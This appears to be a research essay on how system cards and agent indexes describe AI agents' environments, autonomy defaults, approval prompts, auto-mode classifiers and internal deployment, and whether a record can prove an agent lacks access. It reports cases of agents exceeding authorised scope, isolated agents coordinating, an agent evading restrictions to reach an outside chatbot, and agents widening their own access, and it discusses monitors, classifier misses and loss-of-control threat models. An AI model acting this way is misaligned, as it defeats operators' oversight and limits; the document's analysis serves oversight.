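Neither the system card nor the Index shows whether ChatGPT agent has memory or unrestricted terminal access in December 2026, because the card describes the product at its release and the Index describes it about five months later. To find out, a buyer would need to check OpenAI's current product documentation and the account's settings.

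### Cards for the models of 2026

Newer cards tend to cover a model that runs in many products, which makes its environment harder to describe. GPT-6 Astra, for example, is available in ChatGPT and through OpenAI's API. It also powers "dots", always-on agents that OpenAI described in an appendix added to the card on September 29. A single list of tools could not describe both a chat window and an always-on agent equally well.

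In the card's main cybersecurity finding, OpenAI judges that Astra can find unknown security flaws and develop ways to exploit them in many well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". In Sharkey and colleagues' terms, this is a claim about Astra's absolute capabilities, not about what any one product built on it can do.

OpenAI often specifies which safeguards were active in a test. It ran its main tests of harmful requests without system-level safeguards, to check that the model's own behaviour was good enough. It also tested jailbreaks on the model alone, and notes that production has further protections, such as classifiers that detect harmful content. It ran the tests for users under 18 with age-specific protections on, so the under-18 and general scores come from different environments as well as different questions.

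OpenAI's shorter announcement is less clear. It describes a new test, informed by the Hugging Face incident, of whether a model exceeds its authorised scope when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol "without production safeguards" did so in 48% of cases and Astra in 0%. It is unclear from the sentence whether Astra also ran without safeguards, so the improvement may have come entirely from the model or partly from safeguards.

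The Astra card also has a section on internal use, the environment the public can usually see least. OpenAI describes encrypted copies of the model, tighter access controls and monitoring of every internal run that uses tools. The monitoring system alerts people who can stop the work. Staff had to complete alignment tests and a period of restricted use before making Astra more widely available inside the company as a coding agent.

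One of the card's tests approximates this internal environment. In a simulation based on more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The result is fairly good evidence about coding work at OpenAI, but weaker evidence about an office assistant that reads mail from strangers, since the tools and likely attacks differ. OpenAI later added a similar caution to the card: "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

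OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), published on November 17, again has a separate section on internal deployment. Mowshowitz summarises the internal controls as similar to the external ones. If so, results from one environment may be evidence about the safeguards in the other, but employees and customers could still have different tools or data.

Customers can vary the environment further. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the models run in ChatGPT Work, in Codex and through the API. OpenAI's developer documentation for *GPT-6.2* covers web search, computer use, MCP connections, plugins, and sandboxes that either OpenAI or the customer hosts. A customer's choice of tools, network limits and approval rules therefore may not match any setup OpenAI tested.

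Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 explains that these are two configurations of one model. Fable is for general use and has extra safeguards that block certain biology and cybersecurity tasks. A reader can at least tell from the name which configuration Anthropic tested.

Readers cannot tell from the names which results apply to both configurations. When Anthropic released the earlier pair, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, it found a low level of misaligned behaviour in Mythos 5 and expected Fable 5's level to be similar because the underlying model was the same. That is a sensible inference about the model's tendencies, at least when the two configurations have the same tools and instructions. But Mythos 5's results would be a poor basis for estimating how often Fable 5 helps with dangerous requests, because the extra safeguards are meant to change that rate.

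Anthropic released Fable 5.2 in November. Its *Claude Fable 5.2* announcement states that the benchmark scores come from tests with safeguards on unless otherwise noted. It also labels some results with test conditions, such as "with tools" for a general-knowledge exam, "no tools" for reading charts and "high effort" for freelance projects. These short labels prevent some obvious mistakes, but they don't specify which tools the model had or whether it could use the internet.

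| Release (2026) | Where or how the model runs | How the tests relate to what customers use |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Two configurations of one model with different safeguards | Anthropic applies the alignment result for Mythos 5 to Fable 5 |
| GPT-6 Astra | ChatGPT, Codex, the API, dots and other companies' harnesses | Many safety tests omit production safeguards; the under-18 tests include protections |
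| Claude Fable 5.2 | A configuration with safeguards | Benchmark scores include safeguards unless noted |
| GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | ChatGPT Work, Codex and the API, with hosted or self-hosted sandboxes for agents | An API customer's tools and sandbox may match no published test |

For all four releases, the developer cannot give one set of approval rules for every environment the model runs in. The ChatGPT agent card covered one product, so it could describe when the agent paused and which requests its terminal could send. If the employer's office assistant ran on one of the newer models through an API, whoever built its harness would need to provide a similar description.

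### Stating the environment with every result

A system card needs to describe the environment for each result, not just once at the start, so that readers know what the result applies to. The environment can change from one test to the next. In the ChatGPT agent card, the agent could browse in some tests but not in others, some tests used a version trained not to refuse, and one set was apparently run partly before and partly after a change in the product.

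Developers can easily make small errors in these descriptions. Two days after publishing its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic corrected the name "Mythos" to "Fable" on figures in three sections. It also changed the effort level for one of Fable 5's best results from "max" to "high". OpenAI revised Astra's scores on a health benchmark because it had misconfigured the original test. The companies deserve credit for these corrections, and their public change logs let readers see which claims changed.

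Developers have several reasons to keep the descriptions short, and security is the most persuasive. OpenAI withheld details of attacks on ChatGPT agent, and of the resulting fixes, to avoid giving future attackers a "roadmap". It also listed only some of its defences against prompt injection. An exact list of the words that trigger a filter would help an attacker more than it would help the supplier.

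Descriptions also go out of date. OpenAI designed its monitors so that it could update them rapidly when it learned of new attacks, and a card that described each version would need constant revision. The cards are already long (the one for GPT-6 Astra runs to tens of thousands of words), and a full technical specification beside every score would make the results hard to find.

These reasons justify leaving out much of the detail, but not the basic conditions of a test. One line would cover the conditions for the hacking challenges in the ChatGPT agent card: no browsing, a Linux system with standard hacking tools, a command harness and 12 attempts per challenge. The line for the injection tests could be "visual browser, no monitors or filters". An attacker gains little from learning that a monitor was off during a test, but a reader who doesn't know this could badly misjudge the score.

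## Default settings, users' settings and actual use

A system card or index entry usually describes an agent as its developer ships it. The employer may have changed the office assistant's settings since then, and employees may supervise it more or less closely than the settings suggest. It helps to separate three things:

- **Default autonomy** is what the agent may do without its user before anyone changes a setting.
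- **Set autonomy** is what it may do once a user or administrator has configured it.
- **Exercised autonomy** is how much it actually does without anyone's involvement.

Suppose the assistant asks for approval before every email by default. If the employer turns this off for emails to existing suppliers, the assistant's set autonomy is higher than its default autonomy. Its exercised autonomy may still be fairly low if the employee watches the outgoing messages and often stops one. If a colleague keeps the prompts but approves them without reading them, that colleague's assistant has low default and set autonomy but high exercised autonomy.

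Most public records cover only the default settings. The AI Agent Index by Staufer and colleagues documents default configurations and often a range of possible autonomy levels, but not how many users choose each setting. For example, HubSpot's agent builder requires approval by default, but customers can also deploy agents that start automatically and work in the background without approval. The Index does not show how many customers do this.

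Developers differ a lot in how much autonomy they give coding agents. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about 11 activities, such as testing and planning. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, while differences between activities explained only 2.1%. Most of the variation remained unexplained, and the answers are self-reports from a sample that was not meant to be representative. Even so, a product's default seems a poor guide to what a particular developer allows. Wu and colleagues had planned to use the five autonomy levels of Feng and colleagues, but pilot participants found them hard to interpret, so the survey used a simple scale from close supervision to independent work.

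### Anthropic's study of actual use

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (February 2026) reports how much autonomy agents exercise in use. The data are from late 2025 and early 2026 and cover Claude Code, Anthropic's own product, and the company's public API, which thousands of customers use to build agents. Anthropic could follow whole sessions in Claude Code but could analyse only individual tool calls on the API. Claude classified the data because privacy constraints kept the researchers from inspecting them by hand.

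By default, Claude Code at the time asked users to approve each action. New users, with fewer than 50 sessions, turned on full auto-approval in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Anthropic attributes the increase mainly to growing trust, but some of it may be due to selection. The analysis covered people who had signed up after September 19, 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by February had averaged about five a day or more. Such heavy users may have preferred auto-approval from the start.

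Experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when Claude starts working until it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted. Anthropic concludes that experienced users move from approving each action to monitoring the work and stepping in when necessary. This is plausible, but a turn without approval prompts can contain many more actions, so experienced users could interrupt more turns and still intervene less often per action. Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks.

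The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The 99.9th percentile of turn length grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, then fell somewhat. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long, so the figure is a sign of what the most ambitious users were doing and a poor guide to ordinary sessions.

Turn lengths grew smoothly across model releases, and Anthropic infers that better models were not the only cause and that models could handle more autonomy than people gave them. The first inference is reasonable, but the second is harder to establish from turn lengths, because a long turn may contain a difficult task or just slow work. Anthropic also cites its own employees' sessions, in which the average number of human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled.

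An agent can also exercise less autonomy than its settings allow. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It stopped most often to offer the user a choice between approaches (35% of stops). Only 11% of stops were to get approval for an action, so a record of approval rules would not show most of these pauses.

Anthropic sampled 998,481 tool calls from its API. It estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and that 73% had a human in the loop in some way. Only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible.

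The 73% is best read as an upper bound because, in manual checks, Claude sometimes found human involvement where there was none. It was nearly always right when it found no involvement. Human involvement was lower for more complex goals, at 67% of tool calls for the most complex and 87% for the simplest.

The sample represents tool calls, not agents. If one coding agent makes 900 supervised edits and 100 shopping agents each make one unsupervised purchase, 90% of the tool calls have a human in the loop even though 99% of the agents are unsupervised.

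The 0.8% figure for irreversible actions depends just as much on the mix of work. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, where people can usually test a change and undo it. Anthropic's example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, so an office assistant that writes to suppliers all day would have a much higher share.

### What a model provider cannot see

When a customer builds an agent on Anthropic's API, Anthropic can analyse the requests to its model and the tool calls the model proposes, but it often cannot see what the customer's harness does with those calls.

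If the employer built its office assistant this way, Anthropic might see the model propose an email to the supplier but not see that the harness held the email until an employee had read it. The agent would then look more autonomous than it was. Anthropic also could not reliably link the request to earlier ones from the same task, because it has no dependable way to group API requests into sessions.

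The groups of actions that look riskiest are among the hardest to interpret, because some of the actions may not be real. Anthropic could not tell whether the financial trades Claude ordered went through, and it believes many apparent data thefts were safety evaluations.

Claude Code avoids several of these problems because Anthropic runs the whole product. A later Anthropic study covered about 400,000 interactive Claude Code sessions between October 2025 and April 2026. But the supplier would not learn much about office assistants from a larger sample of coding sessions. The employer is better placed than the model's developer to connect an office assistant's settings, the approvals and the emails that went out.

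### How the Claude Code entry went out of date

The approval field in the AI Agent Index's entry for Claude Code lists running terminal commands, editing files and reading files outside the starting folder as actions that need permission. Its guardrails field adds that actions such as edits and commands "require explicit user approval". The entry fairly described the default on December 31, 2025, the Index's cutoff date. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) likewise describes a default under which every file write and terminal command needed approval.

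In 2026, Anthropic replaced that default in stages with auto mode, in which software reviews actions in the user's place:

| Date in 2026 | Change |
|---|---|
| March 24 | Auto mode becomes available as a research preview on the Team plan |
| July 10 | Auto mode becomes generally available to Claude Code users |
| August 14 | It becomes the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans |
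| October 22 | Anthropic announces that most Claude apps on Pro, Max and Team will follow a week later |
| By late November | It is the default on every plan and provider for interactive terminal and VS Code sessions |

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the August change to auto mode a week in advance, and Hall's *PSA* (2026) reported on August 14 that it had taken effect. Customers on the Enterprise plan and those using the API or other companies' clouds initially had to opt in.

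According to Anthropic's documentation, the current default, introduced in November, requires version 2.1.283 or later. Organisations with Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy rules still start in manual mode. From version 2.1.302, non-interactive runs do too, unless someone sets another mode. When such a run is in manual mode, Claude Code denies any action that needs approval and has not received it in some other way. Users who had already chosen a different default generally keep it.

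The entry's approval field is therefore accurate for manual mode but no longer for a typical new session. Its autonomy range of L1 to L4 is less outdated, because the annotator had already noted that users could turn on automatic approval. The AI Agent Index describes itself as a snapshot and accepts corrections, so the entry is outdated rather than mistaken. But a buyer who read the entry in December 2026 without checking its date could easily expect approval prompts that never appear.

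Smaller changes happen much faster. Anthropic's changelog (2026) lists updates to Claude Code on seven dates between October 30 and November 10. On November 3, Anthropic added a check that asked the user before a web or terminal request sent out their account's email address. On November 9, it narrowed the check to certain terminal commands and made it refuse them without asking, so a precise description of the first rule would have been correct for six days.

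### What auto mode does

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an early version in which read-only tools and actions the user has specifically allowed run immediately. Edits inside the project folder also run immediately, because the user can review and reverse them later. A second AI model, called a classifier, reviews the rest, including terminal commands and web requests.

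The classifier first makes a quick decision that errs towards blocking, then reasons more carefully about any action it flagged. It sees the user's messages and Claude's tool calls but not Claude's explanations, so Claude cannot persuade it that a risky action is harmless. After a block, Claude looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the user has to approve actions manually again. As with the research agent, whether this arrangement raises the agent's autonomy level depends on what happens after a refusal.

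Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude Code now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the previous default. Some of that increase is automatic, because the prompts that were removed were themselves interruptions. Still, it shows how much a developer can raise exercised autonomy by changing a default that many users leave alone.

### What "approval required" is worth

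It is unclear how much protection the old default gave. Anthropic reports that users approved 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; its earlier figure was 93%.

A high approval rate does not prove that users are careless. If only one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of commands. Anthropic's comparison with plans is stronger evidence of carelessness, since users rejected 39% of the plans Claude presented but only 3% of individual permission requests. But users may reject a plan for many reasons other than danger, so this comparison is not conclusive either.

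Users' settings are clearer evidence that the default overstated the protection. Around June 2026, a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypasses permission checks. Nearly half of active users of the terminal version had written their own rules for allowing commands, and many of those rules permitted any program in a language such as Python. Anthropic considers such a rule practically the same as allowing every command. For these users, "explicit approval required" was inaccurate before the default changed.

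To test whether people notice dangerous commands, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. They worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. Approving it had no harmful effect. The testers rejected the command in 13.6% of cases, while auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

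Anthropic also gives the number of cases in which only the tester or only auto mode blocked the command. The rest of the comparison follows by subtraction:

| | Auto mode blocked it | Auto mode allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Requiring both approvals would have stopped 943 commands, only six more than auto mode alone. The testers also became less careful as a session went on, rejecting about 17% of dangerous commands early on but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

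The study is strong evidence that approval prompts can fail badly, but the exact rate may not apply to real work. The testers had none of their own files or customers' data at stake, so they may have been less careful than usual. Anthropic ran the study to support a product change and had a commercial reason to reduce interruptions. The same announcement promotes auto mode as a way to get more work done. The planted commands were also clearly dangerous, so they may be easier for an automated check to catch than ambiguous ones.

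Anthropic's earlier, more realistic test used 52 actions from its own sessions in which Claude had gone beyond what the user wanted. The classifier missed 17% of them. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to. For example, a user who asks Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change has not necessarily agreed to let it overwrite the project's history. Anthropic called auto mode "arguably a regression" for someone who reviews every action carefully.

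Auto mode also did better in Anthropic's data from real sessions, but this comparison is weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety system flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode contained a serious harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. Users chose their own modes, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The percentages also apply only to flagged sessions, so they would be misleading if the system flagged harmless sessions more readily in auto mode than with manual approval.

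Outside testers have also examined auto mode at Anthropic's request. Apollo Research built synthetic attacks and suggested improvements, and the classifier's miss rate on Apollo's attacks then fell from 12% to 7%. Trajectory Labs made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models in auto mode, and none succeeded. However, the average success rate was 0.09% when Anthropic's latest models ran with permission checks bypassed, so the models' own resistance probably explains most of this result.

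### Independent evidence on approval

Researchers outside Anthropic have also found that people approve actions they should question, though not always as often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) studied 113 people without professional software backgrounds as they supervised a simulated day of 18 agent actions involving email, purchases and personal data. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had requested.

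Participants who reviewed every action let through 40.3% of the overreach, so they blocked about 60%, far more than the 13.6% in Anthropic's test. But the tasks were very different. Yan's participants saw only 18 actions and had seven chances to notice a problem, while Anthropic's testers had one chance among what could be dozens of routine prompts. People may pay more attention when problems are common, but problems should be rare in real use.

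In a separate group in Yan's study, an AI model reviewed the actions and let through about 46% of the overreach. This is no evidence that automated review is generally better than human review, although the model was not Claude Code's classifier.

A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for categories such as spending money. They let through about 60% of the overreach, the most of the three groups. A record of their settings would have looked cautious, because they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, but they approved most of the overreach when the prompts appeared.

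Wu and colleagues found a similar gap among developers. In their survey, 64% said they often approved at least one type of action without close review, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code. Developers who gave agents more autonomy also tended to approve more actions without close review. These answers may understate the problem, because people do not always know or admit how little they read.

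Some approval prompts would be hard to judge even for an attentive user. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports about agents working with files and found that weaknesses in user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 of these, users had turned on automatic approval, and in 31, the prompt did not give them enough information. Some reports involved both problems. A prompt to run a Python setup script looks routine, but the script could contain any code, so the user would have to open it to judge whether to approve.

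Repeated approval is also an unreliable sign of what users want. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Let the Agent Do It?* that it may reflect fatigue instead of preference. They base this on interviews with 18 software practitioners and a survey of 115, and they advise against software that treats past approvals as permission for similar actions later.

"Approval required" is useful to know because it means the harness will hold an action until someone responds. That gives an attentive user a real chance to stop the action, but it is poor evidence that anyone will. In February, Anthropic argued against regulations that would require approval for every action, saying they would create friction without necessarily improving safety. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but the independent studies give some support to its view of approval prompts.

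### Fields that would describe use

An index or system card could include a few more fields to show how people actually use an agent:

- **Version, date, plan and interface.** These would show which default a user gets. For Claude Code, the answer can differ between a terminal session and a non-interactive run on the same day.
- **Share of sessions in each mode.** The starting mode is not enough. A Claude Code user can change modes with a keystroke, and one option for approving a plan also switches the session to auto mode.
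- **Interruptions and rejected requests.** Each rate needs a stated denominator, because 9% of turns and 9% of actions would mean very different levels of supervision.
- **Review after the action.** A user who lets an agent edit code freely may still read every change before releasing it.

Outsiders can measure some of this for public software projects. Amplifying, which tracks code written by agents, found a human reviewer for 45.5% of 268 changes that larger projects had accepted in mid-2026. The sample is small, and someone may have read a change without leaving a public review.

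Developers of products like Claude Code already have much of the information and could publish it regularly. Anthropic's figures on bypassed checks and hand-written rules predate the August change, so they do not show how many people now use auto mode or have switched back to manual approval.

The supplier would need the same fields for one employer's assistant, such as the share of emails sent without approval last month and how often an employee stopped an email. The employer could calculate these figures from logs if it kept them. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, only 20% of developers said they logged or audited their agents' actions.

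## Can a published record show that an agent lacks access?

Suppose the employer publishes a record of its office assistant. The record lists a calendar, mailbox search, email sending and a browser, and the supplier concludes that the assistant cannot make payments. This is a lack-of-opportunity claim, since the model could certainly fill in a payment form if it had one. The supplier's reasoning has four premises:

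1. The record lists every means of action that the deployment offers.
2. The record describes this deployment as it is now.
3. The limits in the record hold in operation.
4. The harm needs a means that is not on the list, or a use that one of the limits blocks.

Therefore, the agent lacks the opportunity to cause the harm.

The conclusion follows if all four premises are true, so the supplier needs a reason to believe each one. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) takes the same approach to tests of dangerous capabilities. It recommends that developers publish and justify the assumptions behind a safety claim, and that outside experts review the justifications. If a justification is missing, it argues, the results support no conclusion about a model's capabilities beyond the specific tests. The paper's list of assumptions concerns what a model can do, but the approach works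 just as well for access. If one of the supplier's premises is unsupported, the record cannot show that the assistant lacks access, though it may still show what access the assistant has.

### An order from an online shop

The assistant's browser may already be logged in to a stationery shop that keeps the company's card on file. The assistant can open the shop, fill a basket and press the order button, and the shop charges the card. The record lists no payment tool because the assistant doesn't need one. The premise that fails depends on the details:

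| Situation | Premise that fails |
|---|---|
| The record lists the browser but not the saved login | The list is complete |
| An employee logged in to the shop after the employer published the record | The record is current |
| The record says purchases need approval, but the harness does not recognise the shop's one-click button as a purchase | The limits hold |
| The record lists the saved login, but the supplier assumes that paying requires a payment tool | The harm needs something unlisted |

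The word "payment" is also ambiguous. If the shop invoices the company monthly, the assistant can commit the company to pay without moving any money that day. An email accepting a supplier's quote might do the same. The employer could honestly say that the assistant cannot make payments, even though it has placed an order with the supplier.

### Omissions and internal deployment

A missing entry is weak evidence that the agent lacks something, since many records, unlike the AI Agent Index, do not mark confirmed absences. An author may also leave things out on purpose. For example, Anthropic redacted text from the public version of a risk report under its Responsible Scaling Policy that it thought would increase the risk of misuse or reveal commercially sensitive information. These are reasonable grounds for redaction, but they mean that a reader cannot assume the model lacks an affordance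 because the report doesn't mention it.

Omissions are most serious for internal deployment, which *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) defines as making an AI system available only to the organisation that develops it. The paper found no public evidence about which resources and permissions such systems had, so it could only describe plausible ones, such as large amounts of compute, access to the company's code and the ability to change datasets. Without deliberate limits, a system might even have permission to change its own weights or the mechanisms that oversee it.

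An AI company's internal systems probably have wider access than the products it offers customers. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) points out that customer products have limited access to sensitive data and infrastructure. A company could give an internal system detailed data on its users' behaviour, or have it design and run experiments for the next model.

Records published with a product's release come too late to describe this internal use, if they come at all. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before releasing it, according to Stix, Pistillo and colleagues. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use*, by Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues, notes that Anthropic's staff could use Mythos Preview for at least six weeks before the company announced it. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed an internal "Model 2" that it had no plans to release.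 Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company used it heavily for coding and agentic work.

Companies have disclosed more since 2025, and *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) collects the recent figures. In August 2026, about 30,000 agents were doing research and engineering work at Anthropic at any one time. By November, OpenAI's research organisation was using 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each workday of human labour. These figures show how much work the agents do, but not whether any of them could start a large training run without approval.

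Pistillo and colleagues describe such disclosures as voluntary and sporadic, with each company using its own metrics. Anthropic's monitoring figures cover only its "most-used internal platform", and OpenAI reports monitoring in "most" deployment settings. An agent with unusually wide access could be running in a setting these claims don't cover.

Current law does not fill this gap for the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) examines California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. SB 53 requires developers to submit quarterly summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but these summaries are confidential. The EU code requires a description of how a model has been used, including in developing other models. Neither specifies which details about internal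 deployments developers should disclose.

Charnock and colleagues propose a table of disclosures on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Readers would learn much more about internal agents from it, but it has no entry for the tools and credentials that a model has. The closest entry is a list of prohibited uses, with access to computing clusters as one example. A company can prohibit an agent from using a cluster and still leave it with a working login. Pistillo and colleagues come closer to covering access. They would have companies report how much compute agents can allocate to experiments at their own discretion, and what access agents have to training runs and evaluation suites.

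### Split responsibility in HubSpot's Breeze Agents

A developer's record can describe a product accurately but omit important details about a particular deployment. To create one of HubSpot's Breeze Agents, for example, a customer fills in a template and configures what the agent may do and what starts it. HubSpot runs the platform, which automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. Staufer and colleagues call the deployed agent a joint product of the platform and the business, and argue that neither fully controls or can see what the other contributes.

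HubSpot's Breeze Agents mostly act on internal databases and a company's own tools, which Staufer and colleagues consider a natural sandbox. An agent could still cause payments if a customer lets it mark invoices as approved and the customer's accounting program, which HubSpot knows nothing about, pays approved invoices every night. HubSpot's description would still be correct, but a reader could easily infer from it that the agent cannot pay anyone.

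The customer is in a weak position to make claims about the agent's behaviour because it cannot inspect the underlying model. It is better placed to make claims about access, since it chose the agent's tools and accounts. But it still depends on HubSpot to explain exactly what each permission allows and to announce changes. A useful record would therefore combine HubSpot's dated account of how the permissions work with the customer's dated list of the permissions it has granted.

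OpenAI could write more of such a record for ChatGPT Agent on its own, because it controls the model and the harness and can see how the agent is deployed. But Staufer and colleagues note that every company they studied has limited control over interactions with external tools. They also warn that responsibility may be unclear when several companies each supply part of an agent. If a Breeze agent approved a false invoice, for example, HubSpot could blame the customer's settings, and the customer could blame a model it could not examine.

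Even a joint record would be accurate only as of its date. For example, the Index's entry for Claude Code no longer described a typical new session after Anthropic changed the default settings.

### Limits that may not hold

A stated limit describes what a company intends, and the company may not have tested it. HubSpot reports that an outside firm tested Breeze by trying to break into it (penetration testing). According to Staufer and colleagues, HubSpot gives neither the method nor the results, so a reader cannot tell whether the agent's permissions withstood the attempt.

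A safeguard can also work on a company's main product but be missing elsewhere. Anthropic uses classifiers to block help with biological weapons and first deployed models with them in May 2025. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through Anthropic's human feedback platforms, which roughly 50,000 people had access to. This is only indirect evidence about access, because the classifiers limit what a model will help with, not which accounts it can open. But an employer could make the same mistake by requiring approval for purchases in the assistant's desktop app and forgetting to require it in the mobile version.

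Isolation can fail too. In the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another during an evaluation managed to coordinate, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

Some limits depend on people noticing a problem in time. Pistillo and colleagues describe a case that OpenAI disclosed in September 2026, in which an agent got around its restrictions and reached an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring system flagged the behaviour within 15 minutes, and a person began to review it three minutes later, but OpenAI did not end the run until 2.5 hours after that. This might be fast enough to limit the damage from a long research project. But an office assistant can place an order in seconds, so the employer's ability to stop it is very weak evidence that it cannot pay.

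Human review after the fact is weaker still. From Anthropic's figures, Pistillo and colleagues estimate that agents on its most-used internal platform produce 50 to 100 million transcripts a week, of which people review about 50. Automated monitors choose most of what people review, but a person is very unlikely to come across a problem the monitors miss. Anthropic also says it did not extensively evaluate the human review step, so outsiders can't tell how many problems reviewers catch in the transcripts they do read.

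### Other routes to the same harm

Even if the record is complete and current and its limits hold, the supplier may be wrong about what the harm requires. Barnett and Thiergart discuss a similar problem with proxy tasks: an AI system's failure at a proxy task is no longer reassuring if there is an unanticipated route to the dangerous task. They add that the system may notice routes that its evaluators do not. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, likewise argue that blocking an essential step makes one pathway to catastrophe less likely, but that a claim about the overall risk has to account for the alternatives.

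The office assistant's simplest alternative is to ask someone. It can email the accounts department to request payment of an invoice, and an accountant who trusts the employee's address may send the money, even though the assistant never had a card or a bank login. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues therefore include people who take directions from an AI system among its possible means of acting on the world.

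There is some evidence that people are easy to steer. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which participants' AI agents were secretly assigned an option to favour, and participants chose that option 86% of the time. Paying an invoice is different from choosing between options, and an accountant who checks each invoice against an order would be harder to influence. The accounting department's procedures therefore matter more for this route than the assistant's tool list.

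An agent can also get access it lacks through another agent. If the company has a purchasing agent with its own budget, the office assistant may be able to send it a request. Both agents' records could be correct, with the assistant's listing no means of payment and the purchasing agent's listing purchases "on request from company systems". The supplier would have to read both records together to see that the assistant can spend money through the purchasing agent.

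Access also tends to grow. An employee may save a login in the assistant's browser so it can order printer paper, and a colleague may connect the invoicing system a month later. Each change is sensible on its own, but together they may let the assistant make payments without anyone having decided that it should. In *The Loss of Control Playbook*, Stix and colleagues expect economic and strategic pressure to give AI systems broader affordances and permissions. Pistillo and colleagues report Anthropic's finding that Claude sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input, which gives a company that wants faster work a reason to remove approval steps.

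An agent may also widen its own access, for example by resetting a password, so a claim that it lacks access has to rule out access it could gain. *The Loss of Control Playbook* uses the term "state of vulnerability" for a future in which advanced systems have enough access and capability to cause a loss of control if something goes wrong. That includes access the systems could acquire on their own, so a list of what people have granted them would not be enough to rule out such a state.

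### Claims that a record can support

These objections might seem to prove too much. People rely on claims about missing access all the time, and a bank doesn't need a theory of every possible fraud to know that a customer's login cannot open someone else's account. Such claims work because they are narrow and because something other than the customer's good behaviour enforces them. The employer can make claims of the same kind about its assistant:

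| Claim | Evidence that would support it | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| "The assistant cannot make payments" | An account of every shop, colleague, program and agent that could pay | Very little, if anyone could establish it |
| "The assistant asks before buying" | Tests of the model's behaviour | Purchases that the model fails to recognise or makes without asking |
| "On December 1, the assistant's browser had no saved logins" | An inspection of the browser on that date | Later logins and requests to colleagues |
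| "The bank rejects payment orders from the assistant's account" | The bank's settings and a rejected test payment | Cards, credit at shops and payments by other people |

The last two claims largely avoid the problems with the supplier's argument. Neither requires anyone to predict how the model will behave. The employer can show that the bank will reject an order without listing every tool, and the bank's rule works even if an attacker controls the model. The supplier can also see from the date in the browser claim when someone checked it.

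Narrow claims are less useful to the supplier, who wants to know whether an order from the assistant could commit the company's money. The employer can combine several of them to cover the likely routes: no saved logins, no card, a bank that rejects the assistant's orders and an accounting department that confirms every request by telephone. Together, these support the claim that the assistant cannot pay by any route the employer has considered, but don't show that no other route exists. That may be enough for an assistant that orders stationery. The same standard would be too low for an internal agent that helps to train its successor, because a missed route could have much worse consequences.

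The record also needs a rule for when its claims expire. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting on internal models after any significant change or every 90 days, whichever comes first. They cite a proposal by Delaney and colleagues to require an update whenever something invalidates the developer's published safety case. The Delaney proposal suits access claims better, because an employee can save a shop login on the first day of a 90-day period. The employer could list the changes that would end each claim, such as a new login or connector, and have software withdraw the claim when any of those changes occurs.

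A partial record is much more useful for refuting a claim of no access than for supporting one. Let A be the set of means an agent actually has and L the set on its record. A harm may have several routes, each requiring a set of means R, and the agent has the opportunity to cause it if R ⊆ A for at least one route. The employer can show that the agent lacks the opportunity only by finding, for every route, a required means that is not in A. The supplier needs only one route with R ⊆ L to show that the agent has the opportunity. If the record's entries are correct, L ⊆ A, so R ⊆ A even if the record omits other means.

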